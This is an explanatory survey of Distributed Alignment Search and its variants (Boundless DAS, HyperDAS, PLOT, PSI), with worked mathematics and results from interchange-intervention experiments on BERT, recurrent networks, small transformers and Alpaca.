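During training, Geiger and colleagues randomly swapped either one of the variables B1 and B2 or both, each from a different source input. The same rotation has to work for all of these swaps, and its axes are at right angles, so B1 and B2 get orthogonal subspaces. A single neuron can still contribute to both.

Variables can be independent without occupying orthogonal subspaces, contrary to the reasoning in Laird's (2024) *Distributed Alignment Search*, a plain-language guide to the method. Suppose a network stores a variable a along (1, 0) and an independent variable b along (0.6, 0.8), which is not at right angles to (1, 0). Its activations are then a·(1, 0) + b·(0.6, 0.8). To swap a without picking up the source's value of b, we need a direction at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), such as (0.8, −0.6). If the two inputs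 differ in a by 1, this swap moves the activations by (0.64, −0.48), which raises a by the correct 1 but also lowers b by 0.6. A general invertible matrix could give a and b separate coordinates, which a rotation can't do here.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses invertible matrices of this kind, and the theory in *Causal Abstraction* allows any invertible map, including non-linear ones. DAS's restriction to orthogonal matrices is therefore not necessary, but it keeps the method simple.

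Within a variable's subspace, the individual axes have no meaning. Copying the coordinates 5 and 1 along two axes leads to the same point as copying 4.24 and 2.83 along the two diagonals between them. In symbols, if Q rotates the k coordinates among themselves, replacing U with QU changes the axes but not the swap, because

(QU)ᵀ(QU) = UᵀQᵀQU = UᵀU.

The loss is the same for every such Q, so it doesn't favor one set of axes over another. It would therefore be a mistake to interpret the first learned axis on its own. For the same reason, *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compares multidimensional results by the angles between whole subspaces. When k is 1, only the sign of the direction is undetermined.

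### How DAS differs from a linear probe

A linear probe and DAS with k = 1 both produce a direction in activation space, and an investigator can use either direction in the same swap. The probe is trained to predict a label from a weighted sum of the activations, which doesn't involve the network's later layers. The loss in DAS depends on the network's output after a swap, so the training signal passes back through all of those layers.

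The gradient makes this explicit. Let v be the current direction, δ = h_source − h_base the difference between the two activation vectors, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to h_new. Differentiating the one-dimensional swap gives

∇ᵥ loss = (v·δ) g + (v·g) δ.

All the information about the rest of the network is in g. In the digit-adding network, a probe could read i + j from a neuron whose output weight was zero. At that neuron g is zero, so training DAS there improves nothing. In a larger layer the guarantee is weaker, because the term (v·g) δ can also pull v towards input differences that don't affect later layers.

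Emneby and colleagues measured the difference on the open language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it prompts such as a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit reveals the decade. At the last token of the name in layer 8, they fitted an ordinary least-squares probe for the birth year, a ridge probe (which adds a penalty on large weights), and a DAS direction. They trained DAS on squared error instead of cross-entropy because the target is a number. They then swapped the activation's component along each direction between pairs of people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the source person.

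| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after a swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In the first column, always guessing the average year would score 1. The ordinary probe predicts the year by far the most accurately on the data used to fit it, but swapping its direction gives an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. The DAS direction predicts the year least accurately of the three but gives the most accurate swaps, which still leave about half of the original error.

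The least-squares probe fails because it can put large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary. Its weight on each principal direction of the data is the direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a tiny variance can turn a small chance covariance into a large weight, whether or not the network uses the direction. The ridge penalty limits these weights by enlarging the divisor. The experimenters trained the ridge probe in the table only to read the year, but they used the results of swaps to choose the strength of its penalty. The small angle between this probe and the DAS direction suggests that a carefully fitted probe can find much of what DAS finds.

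*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) makes a broader comparison, using 29 grammatical tasks built from pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". It scores each method by how far its swap shifts the log-odds from the base input's word towards the source input's. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS averaged 9.95, a linear probe 3.42 and a random direction 0.01.

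However, DAS optimises almost exactly what this score measures, and Arora and colleagues found that it could also make the models produce arbitrary mappings from inputs to outputs. After they adjusted for this, the order reversed in that model, with the probe scoring 3.79 and DAS 2.48. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) later rebuilt some of the benchmark's results and found that swapping the single DAS direction scored higher than swapping the entire vector, by a median factor of about two. Because this shift is larger than the one from copying everything, it can't measure how much of the source's normal effect passes through that direction.

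### What the researcher has to supply

DAS needs four things from the researcher: the high-level model, the pairs, the place in the network and the dimension k.

The high-level model has to be a runnable program, because its outputs after each swap are the training labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the later variants of DAS it reviews share this requirement. The researcher has to propose the variable, and DAS measures how well some subspace at the chosen place can play its role.

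Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, then searched separately for each of several candidate variables, including the first number alone, the sum of the first two, and the sum of all three. The sum of all three scored perfectly at every layer. This result is little evidence of how the model adds, because that variable is the answer, and a program that uses it specifies no intermediate steps. A high score is informative only if the program's description of the network could have been wrong.

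To draw the pairs, the researcher must know the variable's value on every input and be able to produce inputs with different values. This is easy with shapes or digits but harder with language. For their entailment task, Geiger and colleagues had to choose replacement words clearly more general or more specific than the original, because a pair such as "car" and "tree" has no clear label.

To locate the variable, researchers commonly repeat the search at each candidate layer and token position. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) narrows the search by first swapping whole activation vectors to find the token position with the most effect, then running DAS there.

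The choice of k is partly a hypothesis about the variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses one dimension because its variables have only two values. Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 for their sums and found similar results with each. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced an extension, Boundless DAS, that learns k along with the rotation.

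## How are the place and the size of the subspace chosen?

A single run of DAS learns a subspace of one fixed dimension at one layer and token position. An investigator who doesn't know where a variable sits has to repeat the run for every combination, so a full search takes

variables × layers × token positions × dimensions

runs. In a small network this is affordable. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, timed a full search for the two variables of hierarchical equality in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Trying every dimension from 1 to 16 makes 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 runs, which took about three minutes on an ordinary laptop chip.

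In a language model with 4,096 numbers per token, the subspace at each layer and position can have anywhere from 1 to 4,096 dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* reports that one alignment run on a model of this size takes about an hour and a half. At that rate, trying every size at a single layer and position would take 256 days. Researchers therefore try only a few sizes and may miss the right one.

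Fixing the dimension in advance still leaves many places to try. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* took its dimensions from earlier DAS results and swept only layers and a few candidate token positions. A 26-layer model with two candidate positions needed 52 runs per variable, and a 32-layer model with three needed 96. The sweeps took 1,188 runs in total.

### Boundless DAS learns the dimension

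Boundless DAS learns the size of each subspace during training, which removes the need to search over dimensions. It learns a full rotation of the layer, assigns each variable a block of consecutive rotated coordinates, and learns where each block ends. Requiring the coordinates to be consecutive doesn't limit which subspaces it can choose, because the rotation can put any direction in any position.

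A sharp edge would give gradient descent nothing to work with. If the block ends at coordinate 300.2, moving the edge to 300.3 changes neither the swap nor the loss. Boundless DAS therefore starts with a blurred edge. For a variable whose block runs from b₁ to b₂, the share of coordinate i that comes from the source is

M(i) = sigmoid( (i − b₁) / β ) · sigmoid( (b₂ − i) / β ),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the temperature β sets the width of the blur. The swap becomes

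h_new = Rᵀ( (1 − M) ∘ R h_base + M ∘ R h_source ),

where ∘ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate.

During training, β falls from 50 to 0.1. Suppose the block runs from 0 to 300. At β = 50, coordinate 290 takes 55% of its value from the source and coordinate 310 takes 45%, so a small shift of the edge changes many coordinates slightly, which changes the loss. At β = 0.1, coordinate 290 comes entirely from the source and coordinate 310 entirely from the base. For the final test, the method rounds every share to 0 or 1, which makes the operation an ordinary subspace swap again.

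If the subspace is too large, the swap copies information that should have stayed with the base, and if it is too small, the swap misses part of the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In successful runs, accuracy held steady as the subspaces shrank, and each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. In the other runs, the subspace shrank to zero dimensions.

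DAS with a known k learns only k rows of the rotation, but Boundless DAS has to learn all 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, because k isn't fixed beforehand. It also still requires a search over places. The search covered 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers and every token from the first digit of the query onwards. All the experiments together took about two weeks on 16 graphics cards.

### HyperDAS chooses the token positions

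The right token position can change from one sentence to the next. A model may split "Vienna" into pieces that end in "nna" but keep "Paris" whole, and researchers often assume that the last piece of a name holds the information about it. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose the position, though the researcher still picks the layer. For each pair of inputs, the method works as follows.

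1. The hypernetwork takes in a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", together with the activations of the language model on the base ("Vienna is in") and the source ("I love Paris").
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving a base token alone. During training, these scores act as weights, so a base token can receive a blend of several source tokens. In the final test, each token has at most one partner.
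3. It produces a vector v that adjusts a shared subspace to suit the variable.
4. The method swaps the adjusted subspace between the paired tokens, and the loss trains the hypernetwork and the shared subspace together.

The adjustment in the third step is a Householder transformation, which reflects the space in the plane at right angles to v:

U_new = U H, with H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv).

A reflection preserves lengths and right angles, so the new axes can still be used for a swap. With two neurons, the reflection given by v = (1, −1) exchanges the neuron axes, so the direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 1).

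In HyperDAS, v depends on the two inputs as well as the description, so the subspace can differ slightly for every pair. Its claim about the network is therefore weaker than that of DAS, which requires one subspace that works for all pairs. In practice, the vectors for one attribute lie close together, though vectors for different attributes of the same kind of entity are also fairly similar.

HyperDAS scored 84.7 with Llama-3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that rewards changing one attribute of an entity while leaving the others unchanged. A version of DAS trained for the same two goals, but restricted to the last token of the entity's name, scored 76.0. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the data.

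Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful tool might add information to the model instead of revealing what is there, and their own trials gave them reason to. Suppose the base sentence asks for Vienna's country and the description names its latitude. The swap should then leave the answer unchanged. An early version of the hypernetwork had access to both the question and the description, and it learned to skip the swap whenever the two named different attributes. It was scored as correct for preserving the country, even though it had not separated latitude from country. Sun and colleagues now hide from the hypernetwork the part of the base sentence that names the attribute.

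Blending tokens during training also lets the hypernetwork score well without matching source and base tokens one to one. To discourage this, the training adds a penalty when one source token goes to several base tokens. With blending allowed, versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive penalty all scored about 94% on one type of entity. Only the moderate version kept its performance under the one-to-one rule. With no penalty, the hypernetwork had copied one source token into most of the base sentence, and with an excessive penalty it had mixed all the source activations together.

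Even with these precautions, on cities with three-token names, HyperDAS took the information from the last token of the name in at least 95% of source sentences but wrote it into the second-last token of the base. If the variable had a single location, HyperDAS should read and write there. A variant trained to treat base and source alike chose the last token for both, but its average was lower, at 76.9, barely above DAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, one of the five types of entity, and on cities the symmetric variant did slightly better than the original.

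### PLOT compares effects before it searches

PLOT narrows the search without training anything. It assumes that if a part of the network plays the role of a variable, swapping that part between two inputs should change the output in the same way as swapping the variable between them.

For each variable, PLOT runs the program on a set of pairs and lists how each swap changes the answer. It makes a similar list for each candidate part of the network, using the change in the output probabilities. If swapping B1 turns "false" into "true", the program's entry for that pair is (1, −1). A neuron whose swap changes the probabilities by (0.9, −0.9) is at a squared distance of 0.02 from this entry, while a neuron whose swap has no effect, (0, 0), is at a squared distance of 2. Swapping B1 and swapping B2 both flip the answer, but on different pairs, so PLOT can tell the two variables apart by their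 full lists.

PLOT then matches all variables to all parts at once through optimal transport, a standard method for moving mass from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. With u_i as the list for variable i and v_j as the list for part j, it looks for weights Π_ij that minimise

Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²,

plus a term that spreads the weights out and makes the problem quick to solve. Each variable has the same total weight to give away. When many parts are likely to be irrelevant, a relaxed version lets them receive almost nothing.

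In larger networks, PLOT first compares whole layers or time steps and picks the best one for each variable. It then compares pieces within that layer or time step, such as groups of neurons or of principal directions (the directions in which the activations vary most). The investigator can swap the best pieces directly or run DAS at the chosen place. Chang and colleagues compared both options against a full DAS search. Each entry in the table gives the average IIA and the time taken.

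| Task | Full DAS | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, small network | 0.997, 184 s | 0.993, 4 s | not run |
| Four-bit addition, small recurrent network | 0.991, 55 s | 0.936, 20 s | 0.991, 15 s |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.896, 510 min | 0.861, 68 min | 0.875, 25 min |

In the first two rows, pairs on which the variable changes count as much as pairs on which it doesn't, so a part that has no effect would score about 50%.

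The three methods rank differently on the two variables averaged in the last row. The task is to pick the option with the right colour and give its letter, and the program stores the position of that option and then its letter. For the position, full DAS scored 0.922, PLOT followed by DAS 0.881, and PLOT alone 0.764. For the letter, PLOT alone was the best of the three at 0.958. The letter is just the model's answer, so the position, where PLOT alone did worst, is the more informative variable.

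PLOT's direct swaps also have an adjustable strength, which the investigator tunes on a separate set of pairs. A swap can therefore set a coordinate to a value between those of the two runs, or outside their range, and it is then not strictly an interchange intervention. Running DAS at the place PLOT finds avoids this.

### Replacing the program with a list of answers

All these methods still need a full program from the researcher. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI) points out that IIA uses only the program's output after a swap. In PSI, the researcher instead specifies that output directly, with a list of possible answers for each input and a rule for how a swap should change the choice among them.

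For example, the base might be a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the list is the four labels in order. The rule is that the base takes on the source's position, so if the source's answer is its fourth option, the model should answer the base question with A. The researcher doesn't have to specify which option is correct or how the model finds it.

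PSI trains a subspace so that, after the swap, the model's distribution over positions for the base input matches its distribution for the source input. It computes each distribution from the probabilities the model gives the labels. If C is the label in the second position, and the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05, then dividing by the total of 0.85 gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. PSI pairs inputs at random, so nobody has to prepare pairs with known answers.

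On two sets of multiple-choice questions and on the carry in addition, PSI's best layer matched or beat the published DAS score in 10 of 12 combinations of model and variable, and trailed by about a point in the other two. Most of these results come from single runs. On RAVEL, PSI trailed DAS in all six combinations, by 1 to 7 points at the best layer. The model's distribution is a poor guide there. For the continent of a city, the top entry on the list was correct for only 43.8% of prompts.

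The published DAS runs used fewer training steps and fewer examples than PSI. When both methods had the same number of each, DAS scored 91.7% and PSI 90.2% on the position variable at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and versions of PSI with other losses scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. The two methods perform about equally well at that site, so PSI's lead in the main comparison is not evidence that it is a better method. PSI's advantage is in what it requires of the researcher.

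In a further experiment on a prepared set of pairs, variety among the sources mattered much more than careful pairing. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by only 0.07 points when the target was the model's own distribution, and by 1.3 points when the target was the correct answer. Drawing the sources from a narrower range of inputs lowered it by 5.6 points.

Training the subspace on the model's own outputs also changes what it represents when the model is wrong. On 111 pairs of science questions in which the model had answered the source question incorrectly, PSI's swap carried that wrong answer over to the base question 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. Correct answers can therefore be unsuitable training targets if the aim is to describe the network's state, including its errors.

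PSI still takes some work. Whoever writes the list for the carry in 47 + 28 must work out that the two candidates are 75 and 65, which requires knowing what a carry does. The main comparison also used correct answers to discard prompts that the model got wrong, although keeping those prompts lowered the score on Gemma-2-2B by only 0.9 points.

### What a more flexible search can fit

A narrow search can miss a variable that exists. HyperDAS swapped more than one token in 53% of cases, which a search restricted to one token per sentence can't do. When Boundless DAS shrinks a block to nothing, the variable may be absent from that place, or the network may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

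Widening the search brings the opposite risk, that it can find subspaces where a swap produces answers the network doesn't give on its own. *Interpretability at Scale* ran Boundless DAS on a language model with random weights, which got almost none of the task's questions right. The search still found subspaces with an IIA of up to 69%, about the score from always giving the more frequent answer. Swapping activations in these subspaces pushed the model towards "yes" or "no", and another search made it favour "dog" and "give" instead.

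Trying many places also inflates the best score. If an investigator tests 100 useless subspaces on 100 pairs each, with an even chance of success on every pair, the best will typically score about 62%. Scoring the winner again on new pairs removes this effect, but if the new pairs are of the same kind, a subspace that exploits a regularity they all share can still score well. In the random model, the score fell to 0% when the experimenters changed the instructions or put irrelevant sentences in front of them.

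## What has the method shown about networks trained for one task?

The interchange test is easiest to apply to networks trained for a single task, because the task has a known rule. A researcher can write several programs that solve the task and see which one the network matches best. The first such studies, which predate DAS, swapped whole activation vectors inside BERT.

### Word relations in BERT

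In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues wrote 2,678 examples in which the two sentences are identical except that one uses a more general word. Just under half of the examples contain "not", which reverses the entailment. A BERT model trained on ordinary inference data was right on 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was evidently ignoring the negation. After further training on negated examples, it was right on 90.0% of negated examples whose key words had not appeared in that training.

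The experimenters then looked for the variable *lexrel*, the relation between the two words. They tried some swaps at each of 36 candidate places in BERT and ran the full test at the most promising one, the third-layer vector for the changed word of the hypothesis. Pairing every example with every other took about 7 million swaps. They looked for groups of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer, rather than an average score. The four groups they reported had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, together 9% of the data.

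If swaps changed the answer at random, groups of more than 20 would almost never occur, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But it does not show a variable that works across the whole task. The largest group used only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, so its members may have shared something narrower than a general relation of entailment. Geiger and colleagues noted that larger groups might exist, since their search used a quick approximate method and they had tested only one place in full.

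A 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used longer sentences with quantifiers, adjectives and adverbs, such as "every baker eats no bread". The program for this task works up a tree, finding the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between matching phrases, and finally between the sentences. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. The researchers tested the tree's variables one at a time on 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs for each candidate place. For almost every variable, they found a sizeable group of examples on which BERT matched the program, while the groups for the LSTM were much smaller.

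One of these variables is the relation between the two object phrases, for example "bread" and "stale bread". Swaps for this variable worked best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's adjective. Probes detected the relation at nearly every place the experimenters tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

However, BERT's training data also included the matching phrases on their own, labelled with the relation between them. Without these examples, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The study is therefore better evidence that BERT reused relations it had been taught than that such variables arise without direct training on them.

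DAS later gave a different result for the one-word examples. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues used it to search the vector at BERT's special first token, from which the model makes its final classification. In the ninth layer, they found one 256-dimensional subspace for the word relation and another for negation, with an IIA of 100% on the training pairs. The nearest alignment to individual neurons scored 51%, about what an inert part would get.

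They then learned a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation, to see whether it would split into smaller parts. Half of the subspace could play the role of the premise's word, with an IIA of up to 98%. For example, if the base compares "taxi" with "car", copying that half from a source whose premise has "vehicle" makes BERT answer as if it were comparing "vehicle" with "car". The subspace therefore stores information about the premise's word as well as the relation.

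The activations that had seemed to store a relation stored the two words instead, and later layers still had to compare them. The perfect score for *lexrel* could not distinguish these possibilities, because a swap that copies both words also copies the relation between them. The 2020 experiment used a different layer and token, so its vectors may have held something else, but its results don't rule out the same explanation.

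### Equality in a small feed-forward network

The same paper reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchical equality. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and received each object as a random vector of four numbers. It solved the task perfectly, even with objects that were not in its training data.

Geiger and colleagues compared three programs that all give the right answer on every input. The first computes both B1 and B2. The second computes only B1 and does everything else in the last step. The third is a control that only copies the first object, A1, before doing all the comparing in the last step. For each program, they also tried two alignments that use whole neurons, one with the best block of neighbouring neurons and one with the neurons closest to the axes that DAS had learned. The DAS rows in the table use eight coordinates for each variable.

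| Variables in the program | Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Best block of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | Neurons closest to DAS | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| B1 only | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| | Best block of neurons | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| | Neurons closest to DAS | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| A1 only | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
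| | Best block of neurons | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| | Neurons closest to DAS | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, both equality relations have subspaces that work perfectly, while no set of neurons the experimenters tried comes close. Even one coordinate per variable scores 0.88, and two score 0.97.

The control was needed because a flexible search might have fitted any program that solves the task, but here it failed in every layer to fit the program that copies A1. The experimenters also looked for A1 inside the subspace for B1, as they had looked for the premise's word in BERT, and scored 0.51. The first layer therefore holds the result of the comparison in a form from which no rotation recovers the first object. It may still hold more than whether the objects match. In the hand-built network, for example, the code for a mismatch also records which object had the larger number.

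Some of the lower scores are probably due to the search rather than the network. A subspace that works for B1 when the program has both variables should also work when the program has B1 alone, yet the score drops from 1.00 to 0.90. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, DAS scored 0.99 on both programs.

The fall after the first layer is harder to interpret. The network may already have combined B1 and B2 by then, or it may keep them in a form that no rotation can separate. Non-linear maps do much better in these layers, but they have their own problem, which a later section discusses.

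These scores are for training pairs, but the main result has held up since. In 2026, Chang and colleagues timed a full DAS search that scored 0.997 on a network of the same shape. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. It could not raise the score above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were far larger than the 16-number input, so a high score is more convincing in a small network.

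### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a single state vector, which must hold everything it will need later. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared the two architectures on a counting task. The network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger, after which it must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The training data contains no words or symbols for numbers. The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, which use gates to control what enters the state.

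Two programs could solve the task. The up-down program keeps two variables. Count goes up with each demonstration and down with each response, and Phase records whether the responses have begun. The up-up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the totals match.

The programs behave identically on ordinary inputs, but swapping activations distinguishes them. Suppose the base input contains five demonstrations so far and the trigger comes next, while the source input contains three demonstrations, the trigger and one response. Count is 2 in the source, so copying it into the base should make the network produce two responses. Copying the up-up program's demonstration total, which is 3, should make the network produce three.

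Grant and colleagues trained each alignment on 10,000 swaps and tested it on separate ones. A swap succeeded only if the network got every remaining token right, so for Count, swapping a part that had no effect on the output would succeed only when the two counts happened to be equal. When demonstrations and responses used different tokens, the recurrent networks matched the up-down program better than the up-up program. They had learned one number variable that they used for both demonstrations and responses.

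Individual neurons were misleading in an LSTM with a 20-number state. Two of them rose and fell closely with the count, but copying both gave an IIA of only 39.9%, and the errors followed no pattern, such as being off by one. Copying a single direction, found with a linear map whose axes need not be at right angles, gave 82.6% in the same network.

The number variable was also less precise than a variable in a program. In a GRU with 128 numbers in its state, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. The network and the alignment were both trained on more small counts than large ones, which may explain part of the pattern, but Grant and colleagues didn't test this.

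When demonstrations and responses used the same token, rotations instead gave the GRUs low scores on both programs. Linear maps scored above 95% on the variables of both programs. This is possible because Count is the demonstration total minus the response total, and a linear map can subtract. These scores therefore can't determine which program the networks follow. Grant and colleagues conclude only that a linear map can recover the variables and control the network through them, not that the network has separate Count and Phase variables of its own. Linear maps fit a further program less well, scoring 72.2% for GRUs trained with different tokens and 89.4% for GRUs trained with the same one.

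The transformers solved the counting task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues took two-layer transformers and replaced the whole vector at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. If that vector had held the count, the network would have continued from the other sequence's count. Instead, it continued from its original count 96.4% of the time.

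A two-layer transformer cannot keep a running count up to 20. Each update requires the previous count, and a transformer can pass information from one position to another only in its attention layers, so each update uses up a layer. The transformer instead recomputes the count at every step, adding one for each demonstration and subtracting one for each response.

Swapping the value assigned to a single token had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 80.0% in ordinary transformers and 93.5% in transformers trained on sequences with meaningless tokens mixed in. In those sequences, the count can't be inferred from a token's position, so the ordinary transformers were probably relying partly on position.

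### A recurrent network with no linear variables

All the variables so far were stored in a subspace of some kind. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found networks whose variables have no such subspace. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. Networks of every size learned the task, repeating between 95% and 100% of sequences exactly.

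The obvious program has one variable for each position, holding the token at that position. The experimenters tested this program with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to give each position. They copied the subspaces for a random selection of positions from the source and checked whether the network produced the right mixture of the two sequences. They also tested a program in which each variable holds two neighbouring tokens. The table gives the share of successful interventions for each size of the network's state.

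| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks do the task almost perfectly, but swapping either kind of subspace between inputs fails completely in them. Csordás and colleagues found that the gates closed gradually and together over the sequence, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. This suggested that the network encodes a token's position in the scale at which it stores the token.

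A state with two numbers is enough to show how such a code works. Let token *a* be the direction (1, 0) and token *b* the direction (0, 1), and store the first token at full size, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The sequence *a, b, a* becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

To read it back, the network picks the larger coordinate, which gives *a*, and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the coordinate for *b* is larger. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives *a* again. The paper calls these "onion representations" because the network peels off the tokens one layer at a time.

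Changing the second token of the base *a, b, a* from *b* to *a* adds 0.1 × (1, −1) to its state, (1.01, 0.1), and gives (1.11, 0), the state for *a, a, a*. No subspace swap can do this in general, because the three positions differ only in scale, like the digits of a decimal number, and every direction mixes them. For example, the source *b, a, b* has the state (0.1, 1.01), and copying its first coordinate into the base gives (0.1, 0.1). No three-token sequence produces that state, because the coordinates of any three-token state add up to 1.11.

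The intervention in the table's last row works in the same way. It learns a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then adds the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by the scale for that position. Csordás and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an interchange intervention on the non-linear features. It succeeded 87% of the time in the network with 64 numbers in its state. The success rate fell to 21% when they set the parameters that make the scale shrink from one position to the next to fixed values.

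The magnitude code suits a small state because the network only has to distinguish 30 directions, one for each token. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, far too many for each to have its own axis in 64 dimensions.

The experimenters tested whether the subspaces failed because of a flaw in DAS. They ran DAS on small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input while repeating the sequence, and so could not remove each token from their stored state after producing it. DAS did find the variables in these networks.

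The magnitude intervention also succeeds in the large networks, where linear subspaces work as well or better, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is that every linear alternative fails there, along with how the gates behave. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention works in the larger networks because their gates close in an order similar enough for it to imitate.

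Grant and colleagues found a similar effect of size in the counting experiments. GRUs with larger states matched the up-down program better, and they suspect that extra dimensions make two variables more likely to end up at right angles. Nobody has yet shown a magnitude code in a transformer, but Csordás and colleagues think one could arise, since language models also have to fit many features into a limited residual stream.

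### Training a variable into a network

When a search fails, either the variable is absent or the method has missed it. Testing the method on a network where the answer is known helps distinguish the two. Interchange intervention training, which repaired the conjunction network earlier, can produce such a network because the investigator chooses in advance which neurons will hold the variable and then trains the weights to match. DAS uses the same kind of loss to learn the alignment while keeping the weights fixed.

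Geiger and colleagues proposed the training in 2022 partly to improve networks. In the 2021 study, BERT had only partly represented the relations between phrases, and the researchers expected that a BERT trained to represent them fully would solve the task perfectly. A network trained this way can also be used to test search methods. Because the investigator chose where to put the variable, a method that can't find it there has failed. To test DAS, the investigator can put the variable along rotated axes instead of on separate neurons.

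Later work has applied the training outside language. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it on models for patients with type 1 diabetes and notes that the choice of alignment can change the result. According to the paper, a swap loss of zero guarantees that the program is a causal abstraction of the network. As with a perfect IIA, this holds only if the loss covers all the relevant swaps, not just a sample. The training doesn't prevent the network from also holding the same variable in an earlier layer, so finding it there is not necessarily a mistake.

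## What has the method shown about large language models?

A large language model learns from general text, so nobody knows in advance which program, if any, it follows on a particular task. Swapping activations can support three separate claims: that some part of the activations plays the role of a particular variable, that the variable sits at a particular layer and token position, and that the model follows the proposed program containing that variable. The third is the hardest to establish, because different programs can share a variable or predict the same answers.

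### A price between two bounds

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Alpaca had to answer "Yes" if an amount lay between two bounds and "No" if it didn't. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, for example, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 dollars and "No" for 9.50. The experimenters drew the numbers at random, but kept the gap between the bounds at 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps. Within that range, Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

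They compared four programs, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* stores whether the amount is above the lower bound and does everything else in the last step.
- *Left and right boundary* stores one truth value for each bound and answers "Yes" if both are true.
- *Midpoint distance* stores the midpoint of the two bounds and answers "Yes" if the amount is no further from it than half the distance between them.
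- *Bracket identity* stores the two bounds together as one variable and compares the amount with them in the last step.

The programs give different answers for some swaps. Suppose the base is the example above with 3.50 dollars, and the source has bounds of 4.00 and 9.00 and an amount of 5.00. The source's amount is above its lower bound, so copying that truth value into the base leaves the answer at "Yes". Copying the source's bounds instead changes the answer to "No", because 3.50 is below 4.00.

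| Variable swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| One truth value for each bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

There is good evidence that Alpaca has variables for the bounds. Their scores are far above those of random subspaces and about as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task allows. A score can slightly exceed that accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would have got wrong.

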